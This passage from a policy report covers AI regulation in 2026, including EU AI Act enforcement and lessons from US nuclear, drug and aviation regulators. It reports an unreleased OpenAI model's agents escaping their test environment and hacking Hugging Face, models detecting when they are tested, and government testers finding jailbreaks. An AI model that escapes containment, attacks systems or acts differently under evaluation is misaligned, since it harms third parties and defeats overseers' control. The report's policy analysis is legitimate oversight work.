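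Pistillo calls the question open, and his argument is of limited help in the Hugging Face case. The Act would cover OpenAI's internal use only if that use had some link to the EU, such as staff who work there. Because a hacking test is still a test, the Commission would probably also need evidence that OpenAI had already used the unreleased model for ordinary work.

It is also uncertain which incidents must be reported. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Constantin (2026) doubted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the reporting rules cover the unreleased model. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act also leaves unclear how serious an incident must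 be to require a report. In September the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems.

These doubts did not stop the AI Office from asking questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that its requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Legal doubt matters more at the next step, because a company that the Commission fines can go to the Court of Justice. If the Commission lost there, testing could fall outside the Act's reach until lawmakers amended it. A careful official would gather facts before taking that risk. Doubt about the Act's reach may therefore explain why the Commission moved slowly from questions to formal investigations, but it explains little about the years before August 2026, when the Commission could not compel anyone.

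### Trade, China and self-policing

Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials in Brussels had realised that Europe was behind in the technology race and that the AI Act could be an obstacle, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, interviewed in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025). The Commission was under pressure to show that the Act was not an obstacle, and the best way was to get companies to sign the code of practice. It therefore had a reason to keep developers content, whether or not they lobbied it.

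American trade pressure gave the Commission another reason for restraint. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction. Still, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies within weeks of the threat. Trade pressure may have affected the Commission's tone, such as its insistence that these were simple requests, but no public evidence shows that it did.

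The argument about China is that a country that slows its own developers gives a rival the lead without removing the danger. Two governments might both avoid rules that each would accept if the other adopted them too. The record fits this argument poorly. China reviews chatbots before release, though mostly for content. The US government imposed its strongest restriction on one of its own leading developers, reportedly in part because it feared Chinese access to Mythos. Rivalry with China can therefore lead officials to restrict a model as well as to protect its developer. The argument is stronger against permanent licensing, which would delay every new model, than against a single 18-day block.

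Some governments also openly prefer that companies police themselves. The Trump administration and Britain have both relied mostly on voluntary testing, and they intended formal interventions to be rare. Their preference still needs explaining, and companies may have encouraged it.

Honest disagreement about the size of the risk can have the same effect. With the 15% cut-off from the earlier example, an official who puts the chance of danger at 5% would allow a release, and one who puts it at 30% would stop it. Both may be competent and independent, and there have been no frontier AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

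### The case for restraint

The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes the fullest case for doing less. Dickinson's argument, which does not depend on AI being safe, is that lawmakers who act early will probably make mistakes and that those mistakes will be hard to undo.

A good technical rule requires detailed knowledge of products and uses that no legislature can collect. In a fast-moving field, lawmakers also have to write rules before anyone knows which questions the rules should address. For example, some frontier models already fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

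Outdated rules then tend to stay in place. American agencies must follow elaborate procedures to change a regulation, and a court may strike the change down, so many of them don't try. They turn instead to guidance documents and informal pressure, which are harder for outsiders to challenge. Dickinson calls this process ossification.

Large companies can gain from rules they helped to write, which R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* calls "guardrails that double as moats". Users also lose when officials delay a useful product or push a company to make it worse, as with Fable's new classifier.

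General laws, such as those on fraud, negligence and trespass, avoid many of these problems because they apply whatever technology someone uses. Several authorities and private groups relied on such laws after the July hack. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

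A government can also do better by waiting, even when regulation looks slightly better than none today, if time brings better information and a law is hard to repeal. The argument reverses when the harm is harder to undo than the law, as with a biological attack. Restraint is therefore much easier to defend when the risk is a chatbot's bad advice than when it is help with weapons.

### Replies to it

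Defenders of the AI Act reject the claim that law cannot keep up. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes how the Act changed during negotiation. The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and did not address models with thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group where Uuk works, and others pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. National governments proposed separate treatment for these models in late 2021 and 2022, and Parliament added duties for the underlying models in 2023. The final law left much of the detail to a code of practice, which officials can revise more easily than a statute.

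Uuk shows that lawmakers noticed the problem early and fixed it. But more than five years passed between the first draft and the start of enforcement, and critics can fairly cite that delay too.

OpenAI's report on the hack shows what can happen when general law does not provide early warning. By 26 May its models had reached the open internet from their test environment, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began more than six weeks after the internal team first noticed the problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

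A duty to report escapes would have given a regulator those six weeks to ask questions. It might not have stopped the test, though, since OpenAI's staff knew more and let it continue. General law also has gaps when no person intends the harm. California's computer crime law punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

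The case for restraint is strongest against rules that dictate how companies build or test models, because those rules are the most likely to entrench poor practices. It is weaker against requiring companies to disclose incidents. A badly drafted disclosure rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the information it produces helps lawmakers decide whether stricter rules are justified.

### Did alarm matter more than either barrier?

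The summer of 2026 allows a rough comparison, because some possible causes of inaction changed and others barely did.

| Factor | Before the July hack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's power to compel developers | None | In force from 2 August |
| State attorneys general's general powers | In force | Unchanged |
| Federal lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.6 million in the first quarter | $3.6 million in the third quarter |
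| AI Office staff | 145, of whom about 35 worked on enforcement | 38 more posts proposed, subject to the 2027 EU budget |
| Publicly known hacks by escaped models | None | Several, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |

Officials reacted quickly. On 30 July, Soares quoted a European association of small technology companies that called Europe's response "silence". The next day, Commission officials said they were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 24 August, less than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 attorneys general had written to the company, Alabama had issued a subpoena and the AI Office had sent its first requests. The White House was also reportedly considering an independent regulator for AI models, according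 to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

Lobbying had grown and staffing had hardly changed, so neither lobbying nor short staffing was enough to prevent action. The new powers explain part of what happened in Europe, but not why the American states acted when they did, because the states could have investigated OpenAI's laboratory under the same laws a year earlier.

Two California cases allow a closer comparison. In February, the Midas Project complained to the state's Attorney General about an OpenAI model release that had hurt nobody, and no public action followed. After the July hack, the same Attorney General sued OpenAI. The cases also differ in law and evidence, because OpenAI disputed the complaint but admitted the hack. However, it admitted the hack only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, so the admission was itself a result of visible harm.

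In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe long periods of little change in American policy followed by sudden shifts. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so a small group of specialists usually handles each one and little changes. An alarming event brings in new people, and policy may then move quickly.

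Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI applied the idea to AI in a July Transformer article, which apparently predates OpenAI's disclosure. He expected little to happen until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked". His forecast fits the investigations but so far not federal law, since Congress has still passed no frontier AI statute.

Bullock's pattern closely resembles the cycle that Dickinson warns about, in which wonder at a new technology gives way to fear and then to legislation. The alarm that ends inaction can also lead to poor decisions, and the June block on Fable may be an example. The block is also an exception to any rule that harm must come before intervention, because no attack using Fable was publicly known at the time.

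### What public opinion adds

Alarm reaches elected officials partly through voters, two-thirds of whom were pessimistic about AI in the NBC exit poll in November. NDTV Profit also reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centre construction. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than they feared the industry's spending.

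These figures show that the public is ready to accept intervention, but not that public opinion caused it. Surveys had already found majority support for safety regulation by 2025, when regulators were doing little. The exit poll measured pessimism, and a voter can be pessimistic about AI because of jobs or electricity bills without wanting officials to inspect models. Votes on data centres are also about land, water and power.

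The poll came after the main investigations had begun, though politicians could see the mood earlier. Most state attorneys general, including California's and Alabama's, are elected, so they had a reason to respond to it. The European Commission does not face voters directly, but it acted at about the same time. Both had a public hack with an identified victim to respond to.

If visible harm is what prompts officials to act, they will tend to neglect dangers that are not preceded by smaller incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control because no "warning shot" had occurred. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Act's scientific advisers raised a related concern in October, telling the Commission that many incidents may go unreported.

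## What do older regulators show about gaining expertise without being captured?

The companies that make reactors, medicines and aircraft also know more about their products than the officials who oversee them. US agencies have regulated these industries for decades and have found different ways to learn what they need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to submit evidence before it can sell a medicine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Each agency has failed badly at times, for different reasons.

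### Nuclear power: inspectors at the plant

The NRC started its resident inspector programme in 1978. It normally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson described resident inspectors as the agency's eyes and ears. They check what the operator is doing on site, respond to events and report back.

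Inspectors who live near a plant may come to see its staff as friends, which is how cultural capture would begin. The NRC discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships (NRC, 2022). It also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. In the 1990s the limit was five years, and the agency credited it with helping to keep inspectors objective (NRC, 1997). The agency later raised the limit to seven years.

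In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit on how long inspectors can stay at one site to ten years because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Hanson had pointed out that the old rule forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven of the NRC's resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although staffing had improved on earlier years. Rotation protects inspectors' independence, but it also drives some of them away.

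The industry pays for most of this. By law, the NRC must recover almost its whole budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it licenses. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the sum at $818.8 million out of $971.5 million. About $188 million comes from charges for specific work, billed at $337 an hour, and about $631 million from annual fees. Each operating reactor owes $5.55 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Because Congress sets the agency's budget and one reactor's annual fee is less than 1% of it, an owner has little financial leverage over the inspectors at its plant.

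The fees pay for a large staff. In its 2027 budget request, the NRC listed 1,380 full-time posts for operating reactors in 2026, or about 14.5 for each of the country's 95 reactors. It asked for 1,276 in 2027, or about 13.4 each. These ratios are slightly too high because the same staff also oversee 29 smaller facilities, such as research reactors. The EU's AI Office had about 35 people working on enforcement when it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. The NRC's total budget is about 65 times CAISI's for 2026.

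Even with inspectors on site, the NRC missed one of the most serious faults in its history. In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

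GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an inquiry by Congress's auditors, found that the resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the reactor lid and air monitors clogged with it. They did not know that these could be signs of serious damage, and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known. The NRC also considered the owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The inspectors had the kind of access any AI regulator would want, but lacked the training to interpret what they saw.

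The NRC's decision to let the plant keep running is more contested. In August 2001 the agency had asked plants at high risk of cracked tubes to inspect them by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

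The agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, concluded that a desire to save the owner money largely drove the delay. He also thought the staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected both findings. He said that none of the relevant experts had seen a significant safety concern, that the cracks were within the range they had predicted, and that nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion. But GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. The staff may have acted in good faith, but Meserve did not explain in his reply why they accepted the extra risk.

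There is clearer evidence of industry influence in a smaller case. In August 2019, NRC managers met privately with people from the nuclear industry, who asked them to halt experiments on electrical explosions in plant equipment. A manager stopped the tests the same day. The agency later ran them under essentially the same procedures. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the stoppage made about $437,000 of work unusable and added about $377,000 in duplicated costs. The manager had agreed with the industry's technical objections, so this may have been honest persuasion. But the agency did not announce or document the meeting as its rules required, and outsiders had no chance to answer those objections.

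Politicians have since pushed the NRC towards lighter oversight. President Biden signed a 2024 law requiring it to work more efficiently, and President Trump demanded an overhaul in a 2025 executive order. In March 2026 the Commission approved changes to its inspections. Together with others from 2025, these cut routine inspections at a typical reactor from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The agency counts 1,481 productive hours in an employee's year, so the inspections shrink from about 1.4 full-time jobs to 0.8. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that plant owners will also take over the security drills that the NRC now leads, while the agency observes.

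The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends the cuts by pointing to 25 years of improving safety performance and to inspections that rarely found anything. Cutting such inspections is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a good record was also why the agency looked less closely at Davis-Besse. The Commission has ordered an assessment of the cuts' combined effects, due by December 2028, and could restore inspections if safety declines. Tomas Herrera, the Commission's acting secretary, wrote in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing".

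The NRC is losing expertise at the same time. In the nine months to June 2026, 357 employees left and 72 joined, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the people leaving included many senior executives and subject experts. Fees give the agency a dependable income, but elected leaders still decide how many people it can employ and what they work on.

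### Medicines: evidence before sale

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. After laboratory tests, the company needs the FDA's permission to try the drug on people. It then runs clinical trials, usually in three phases, and submits the results as evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Yang (2023), in *The FDA Revolving Door*, cites estimates that development takes an average of 12 years and costs more than $1 billion, and that each day's delay in approval costs a company about $1 million.

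This system puts the burden of proof on the company. An FDA reviewer with serious doubts about a drug can refuse approval without proving in court that it is dangerous. The company also pays for the trials, which produce far more data than a public agency could afford to collect. But the company designs the trials too, so reviewers need enough skill to notice what it did not test.

Taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews until 1992, when Congress allowed the agency to charge companies user fees. In return, the agency committed to deadlines, now normally ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. It hired more reviewers, and within about a decade the median approval time for standard drugs fell from a little over two years to a little over one. The industry's share of the budget for reviewing drugs rose from 27% in 1993 to 75%, or $905 million, in 2017, according to ProPublica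 figures quoted in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

A company that dislikes an FDA decision cannot withhold its fee. But Congress renews the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand, so the industry helps set the conditions under which reviewers work.

The evidence that the fees distort decisions is indirect. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, whose standard for proving capture appeared earlier, and two colleagues found a problem with the deadlines that came with the fees. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from rushing to meet deadlines, which Congress could also impose on a taxpayer-funded agency.

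Independent advice has also declined. Committees of outside experts reviewed 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 and only 6% in 2021, according to a study cited in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. That review raises the possibility that the FDA is deliberately limiting scrutiny, but the numbers alone do not show why the decline happened. Outside advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Of 107 doctors who advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

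### Do reviewers go easy on future employers?

Yang tested this by following 724 FDA reviewers and 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. Of these reviewers, 142 (19.6%) left for drug companies that had submitted applications during the period. Yang compared their reviews with those of colleagues who did not go to such companies, and measured a drug's quality by reports of harmful side effects after approval.

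The results differed by rank:

- Supervisors who later joined the industry had approved drugs that drew more reports of harm, which fits the theory that they were lenient.
- Junior reviewers who later joined the industry had spent longer on their reviews, perhaps to show future employers how able they were.
- Both patterns were stronger for companies in places likely to attract the reviewer, such as near the reviewer's old university.

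The link with location makes it more likely that job prospects influenced the reviews. But side-effect reports are a rough measure, because they also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are. And reviewers who later joined the industry were no more likely than others to approve a drug at the first attempt.

The industry gained skills from the people it hired. Companies that hired junior reviewers later produced drugs with fewer reports of harm, and those that hired senior reviewers were more likely to win approval on the first attempt. Yang did not calculate whether the public gained or lost overall, and warned that a broad ban on such hiring could keep useful knowledge from companies.

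The share who leave for industry may be higher in some specialities. A 2016 study found that at least 15 of 55 cancer drug reviewers later worked or consulted for drug companies, and described this as an undercount, according to RAPS (2016). Restrictions on former staff also have gaps. Internal emails showed that the FDA told departing employees they could still influence the agency "behind the scenes", as long as they obeyed the limits on lobbying, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA staff leaving for industry jobs given 'behind the scenes' lobbying advice* (2024).

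Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, argued in KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* that the review process has too many checks for one person to act improperly without someone noticing. Yang's results partly support this, since junior reviewers were not lenient. But supervisors are one of those checks, and it was their drugs that did worse.

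### Aircraft: checks by the manufacturer's employees

The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it has allowed manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. Large manufacturers run units of these representatives, who stay on the company's payroll. Around the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had roughly 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work. Delegation saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best.

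Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so it was not a neutral finding of the whole committee.

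The investigators traced part of the problem to delegation, because they saw inherent conflicts of interest in a system that deputises Boeing's employees to act for the government (Fortune, 2020). In 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

Boeing also kept important results to itself. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The law did not require Boeing to share the result, and the House committee concluded that it should. Separately, the Transportation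 Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that described the change.

Missing information was only part of the failure. The committee found that FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). That comes close to Carpenter's standard for capture, because managers departed from their experts' view at the company's request. More engineers would not have helped if managers could set their advice aside.

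Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, had told lawmakers that the certification system was not broken but could improve, according to Good Morning America. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules but still let company employees act for the FAA. The agency must now approve each of these employees, and company supervisors who interfere with their work risk fines.

### Four design choices

The table sets out how the agencies differ on four points that an AI regulator would also have to settle.

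| | NRC | FDA (medicines) | FAA (aircraft design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly licence holders, through fees | Drug companies pay about three-quarters, taxpayers the rest | Mostly taxes on aviation; manufacturers pay the staff who act for the FAA |
| Who holds the data | The plant owner, with inspectors on site | The company, which submits trial results | The manufacturer |
| Who may stop a product | The NRC can refuse a licence or close a plant | The FDA can refuse approval | The FAA can refuse certification or ground an aircraft |
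| How long staff stay with one firm | Up to ten years at a plant | No fixed limit, but reviewers handle several firms' drugs | No limit, because the delegated staff work for the firm |

The source of a regulator's money seems to matter less than the conditions attached to it. The clearest evidence of managers yielding to a company comes from the FAA, which gets most of its budget from taxes. Fees did not protect the FDA from politics. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA posts, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical paper.

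Conditions can be part of the fee itself. The NRC's 2026 rule caps the fees the agency may charge for many reviews, partly to make it work faster, so a difficult application can cost the agency more than the applicant pays. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) has proposed reducing or abolishing application fees.

Companies produce most of the data in all these industries. Inspectors at Davis-Besse could see the evidence but did not understand it. FAA engineers never received Boeing's simulator result, which they might have understood. An AI regulator would need both a legal right to such evidence and people who can interpret it.

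Regulators also have more leverage before they approve something than after. While a drug awaits approval, delay costs the company money, so it has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions. Davis-Besse was already running, so a shutdown would have cost its owner money, and the NRC ended up negotiating over when it would happen. The EU's AI Office is closer to the NRC's position in that case, because it can restrict a model but does not approve it before release.

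### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The NRC collects fees from dozens of reactors and many smaller licence holders. If the five major American frontier developers split a regulator's costs equally, the loss of one would cut the regulator's funding by a fifth.

Rotation would also work less well, because an inspector could move among only five companies. Yang found signs that reviewers favoured firms in places that suited them, and nearly every likely employer for an AI official who wants an industry job would be a company under supervision. On the other hand, a small industry should be cheap to inspect. At the NRC's ratio of 14.5 staff per reactor, five developers would need about 73 people, though the ratio may not carry over from reactors to AI laboratories.

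Speed is a bigger obstacle for a system like the FDA's. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks, and the government's review of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, then by the end of a ten-month review a rival could match the model under review with less than a quarter of the computing. Developers also change models and safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, whereas an approved drug stays the same. Continuous inspection of the company suits AI models better than a long review of each version.

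The older regulators also have settled tests. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and the NRC has numerical guidelines for the chance of damage to a reactor core. Such tests can still mislead, as the four-second assumption did. At Davis-Besse, GAO's consultants thought the NRC's risk estimate was so uncertain that it was of questionable value, even after decades of experience with reactors. Frontier AI has no agreed level of acceptable risk or way to measure it. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, a problem that drug trials don't have.

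Finally, some of the danger from AI arises before the product goes on sale. A check at the point of sale would have come too late for the unreleased OpenAI model that helped to attack Hugging Face. The nearest precedent is the FDA's power over drug trials. A company needs the agency's permission to begin testing a drug on people, years before it can sell the drug. An AI regulator with a similar power would decide, before a hazardous test began, whether the developer's containment was good enough.

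Resident inspectors could also have overseen OpenAI's laboratory. They might have noticed the warnings that came weeks before the attack, but they would have needed the knowledge to recognise the danger and the authority to stop the test.

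## How could governments build their own expertise?

The inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor saw the corrosion but did not know what it meant. To avoid the same mistake with AI, governments need people who can interpret what a company shows them. They can hire these people, borrow them from universities and research centres, or learn more from developers by requiring them to share evidence. Britain has gone furthest in hiring, and several American proposals would make CAISI more like its British counterpart.

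### What UK AISI has found and changed

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, inside its science and technology department, and hired some of its leading staff from companies whose models it would test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To compete with company pay, the institute adds an allowance to civil service salaries. In 2025 it advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000 (about $195,000) a year.

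The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that by late 2025 models succeeded about half the time on cybersecurity tasks that an apprentice could do, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, though doing so was getting harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

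In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human specialist about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected one.

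Companies have acted on some of the findings. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of two products. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in coded text, and that it had redesigned its safeguards in response instead of patching one flaw. OpenAI also credited CAISI with finding two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. CAISI can evidently do this kind of work too, though it does not appear in the companies' 2026 vulnerability lists.

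A developer has good reason to fix a jailbreak that a friendly tester privately reports, since the fix usually takes little effort and criminals might otherwise find the flaw. The developer has far less reason to accept advice to postpone a release. No publicly known finding by UK AISI has delayed a model against its developer's wishes, and the institute sees only what companies agree to show it.

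The institute's influence within government comes partly from personal ties. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Another government could copy the institute's budget more easily than these ties.

### Money and legal status for CAISI

CAISI has much less money than UK AISI, and no statute protects it, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. Two proposals from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would write the centre into law. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would leave its work much as it is. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft he released with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026, would also give the centre authority over private auditors of frontier developers. The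 table draws on Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

| | CAISI in 2026 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees from large developers and auditors |
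| Place in government | NIST, the measurement agency | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Developers' cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory reports and outside audits |
| Progress by late November | | Unanimous committee approval in June, no vote by the full House | Split into 11 bills, none passed by the House |

Both amounts are authorisations, which permit Congress to spend the money but do not provide it. Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. According to Roll Call, he proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, would have supported $100 million. That would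 put CAISI's budget slightly above UK AISI's present one. The practical objection is that a small centre could not hire good people fast enough to spend ten times its usual budget well.

A statute would also give the centre continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the congressman called it unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law. But H.R. 9363 would last only five years, so Congress would have to renew it under the next president.

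The bill would also give CAISI more say than it had in the June decisions. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), CAISI's director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

Its confidentiality clause is a more serious concern. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. The clause makes sense as a way to persuade companies to volunteer, but it could prevent regulators from using much of what the government's best experts learn. If a company told CAISI that its model had escaped during a test, California could not use that disclosure to regulate the company's testing. Courts would also have to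 decide whether the clause covers results that CAISI's staff obtain by testing a model the company supplied.

The main objection to the Great American AI Act is to a separate provision, a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. One advocacy group called the ban "a generational mistake", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Transformer judged that it had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

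Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft to avoid sending one huge bill to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped to reunite the pieces for a vote in December. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Trahan is already rewriting the part on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, so that it does not override stricter state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

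The White House is also an obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Funding for CAISI has a better chance than new duties for developers, since Kratsios has said publicly that the centre needs more resources.

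Some funding does not require a new statute. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that the Commerce Department could move existing NIST funds or draw on the department's fund for non-recurring expenses. A one-off payment could buy computing equipment, though it is a poor way to pay permanent salaries. IFP also wants Congress to create a NIST foundation to support recruitment and industry partnerships. If such a foundation took money from AI developers, it would need strict rules about what they received in return.

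### Moving the centre out of NIST

NIST's main work is measurement and voluntary standards, and Kratsios has said that CAISI should concentrate on standards. Supporters of moving CAISI out of NIST want it to judge dangerous models as well. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study a transfer within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national security laboratories and supercomputers.

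The reported condition of NIST's buildings is another argument for leaving the institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a stronger national body, refers to reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling".

Moving CAISI would not guarantee it influence, since it had little say in June even though its own department imposed the controls. The White House has also begun its own transfer without waiting for Congress. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters, citing The Information. The three CAISI officials the administration planned to move in October would report to those two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

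Putting CAISI in the Energy Department would bring it closer to scientists, while putting it in the White House would bring it closer to decision-makers but expose it to more political pressure. An agency within a department would be a compromise, if lawmakers gave it its own budget and a legal right to publish.

### Hiring specialists

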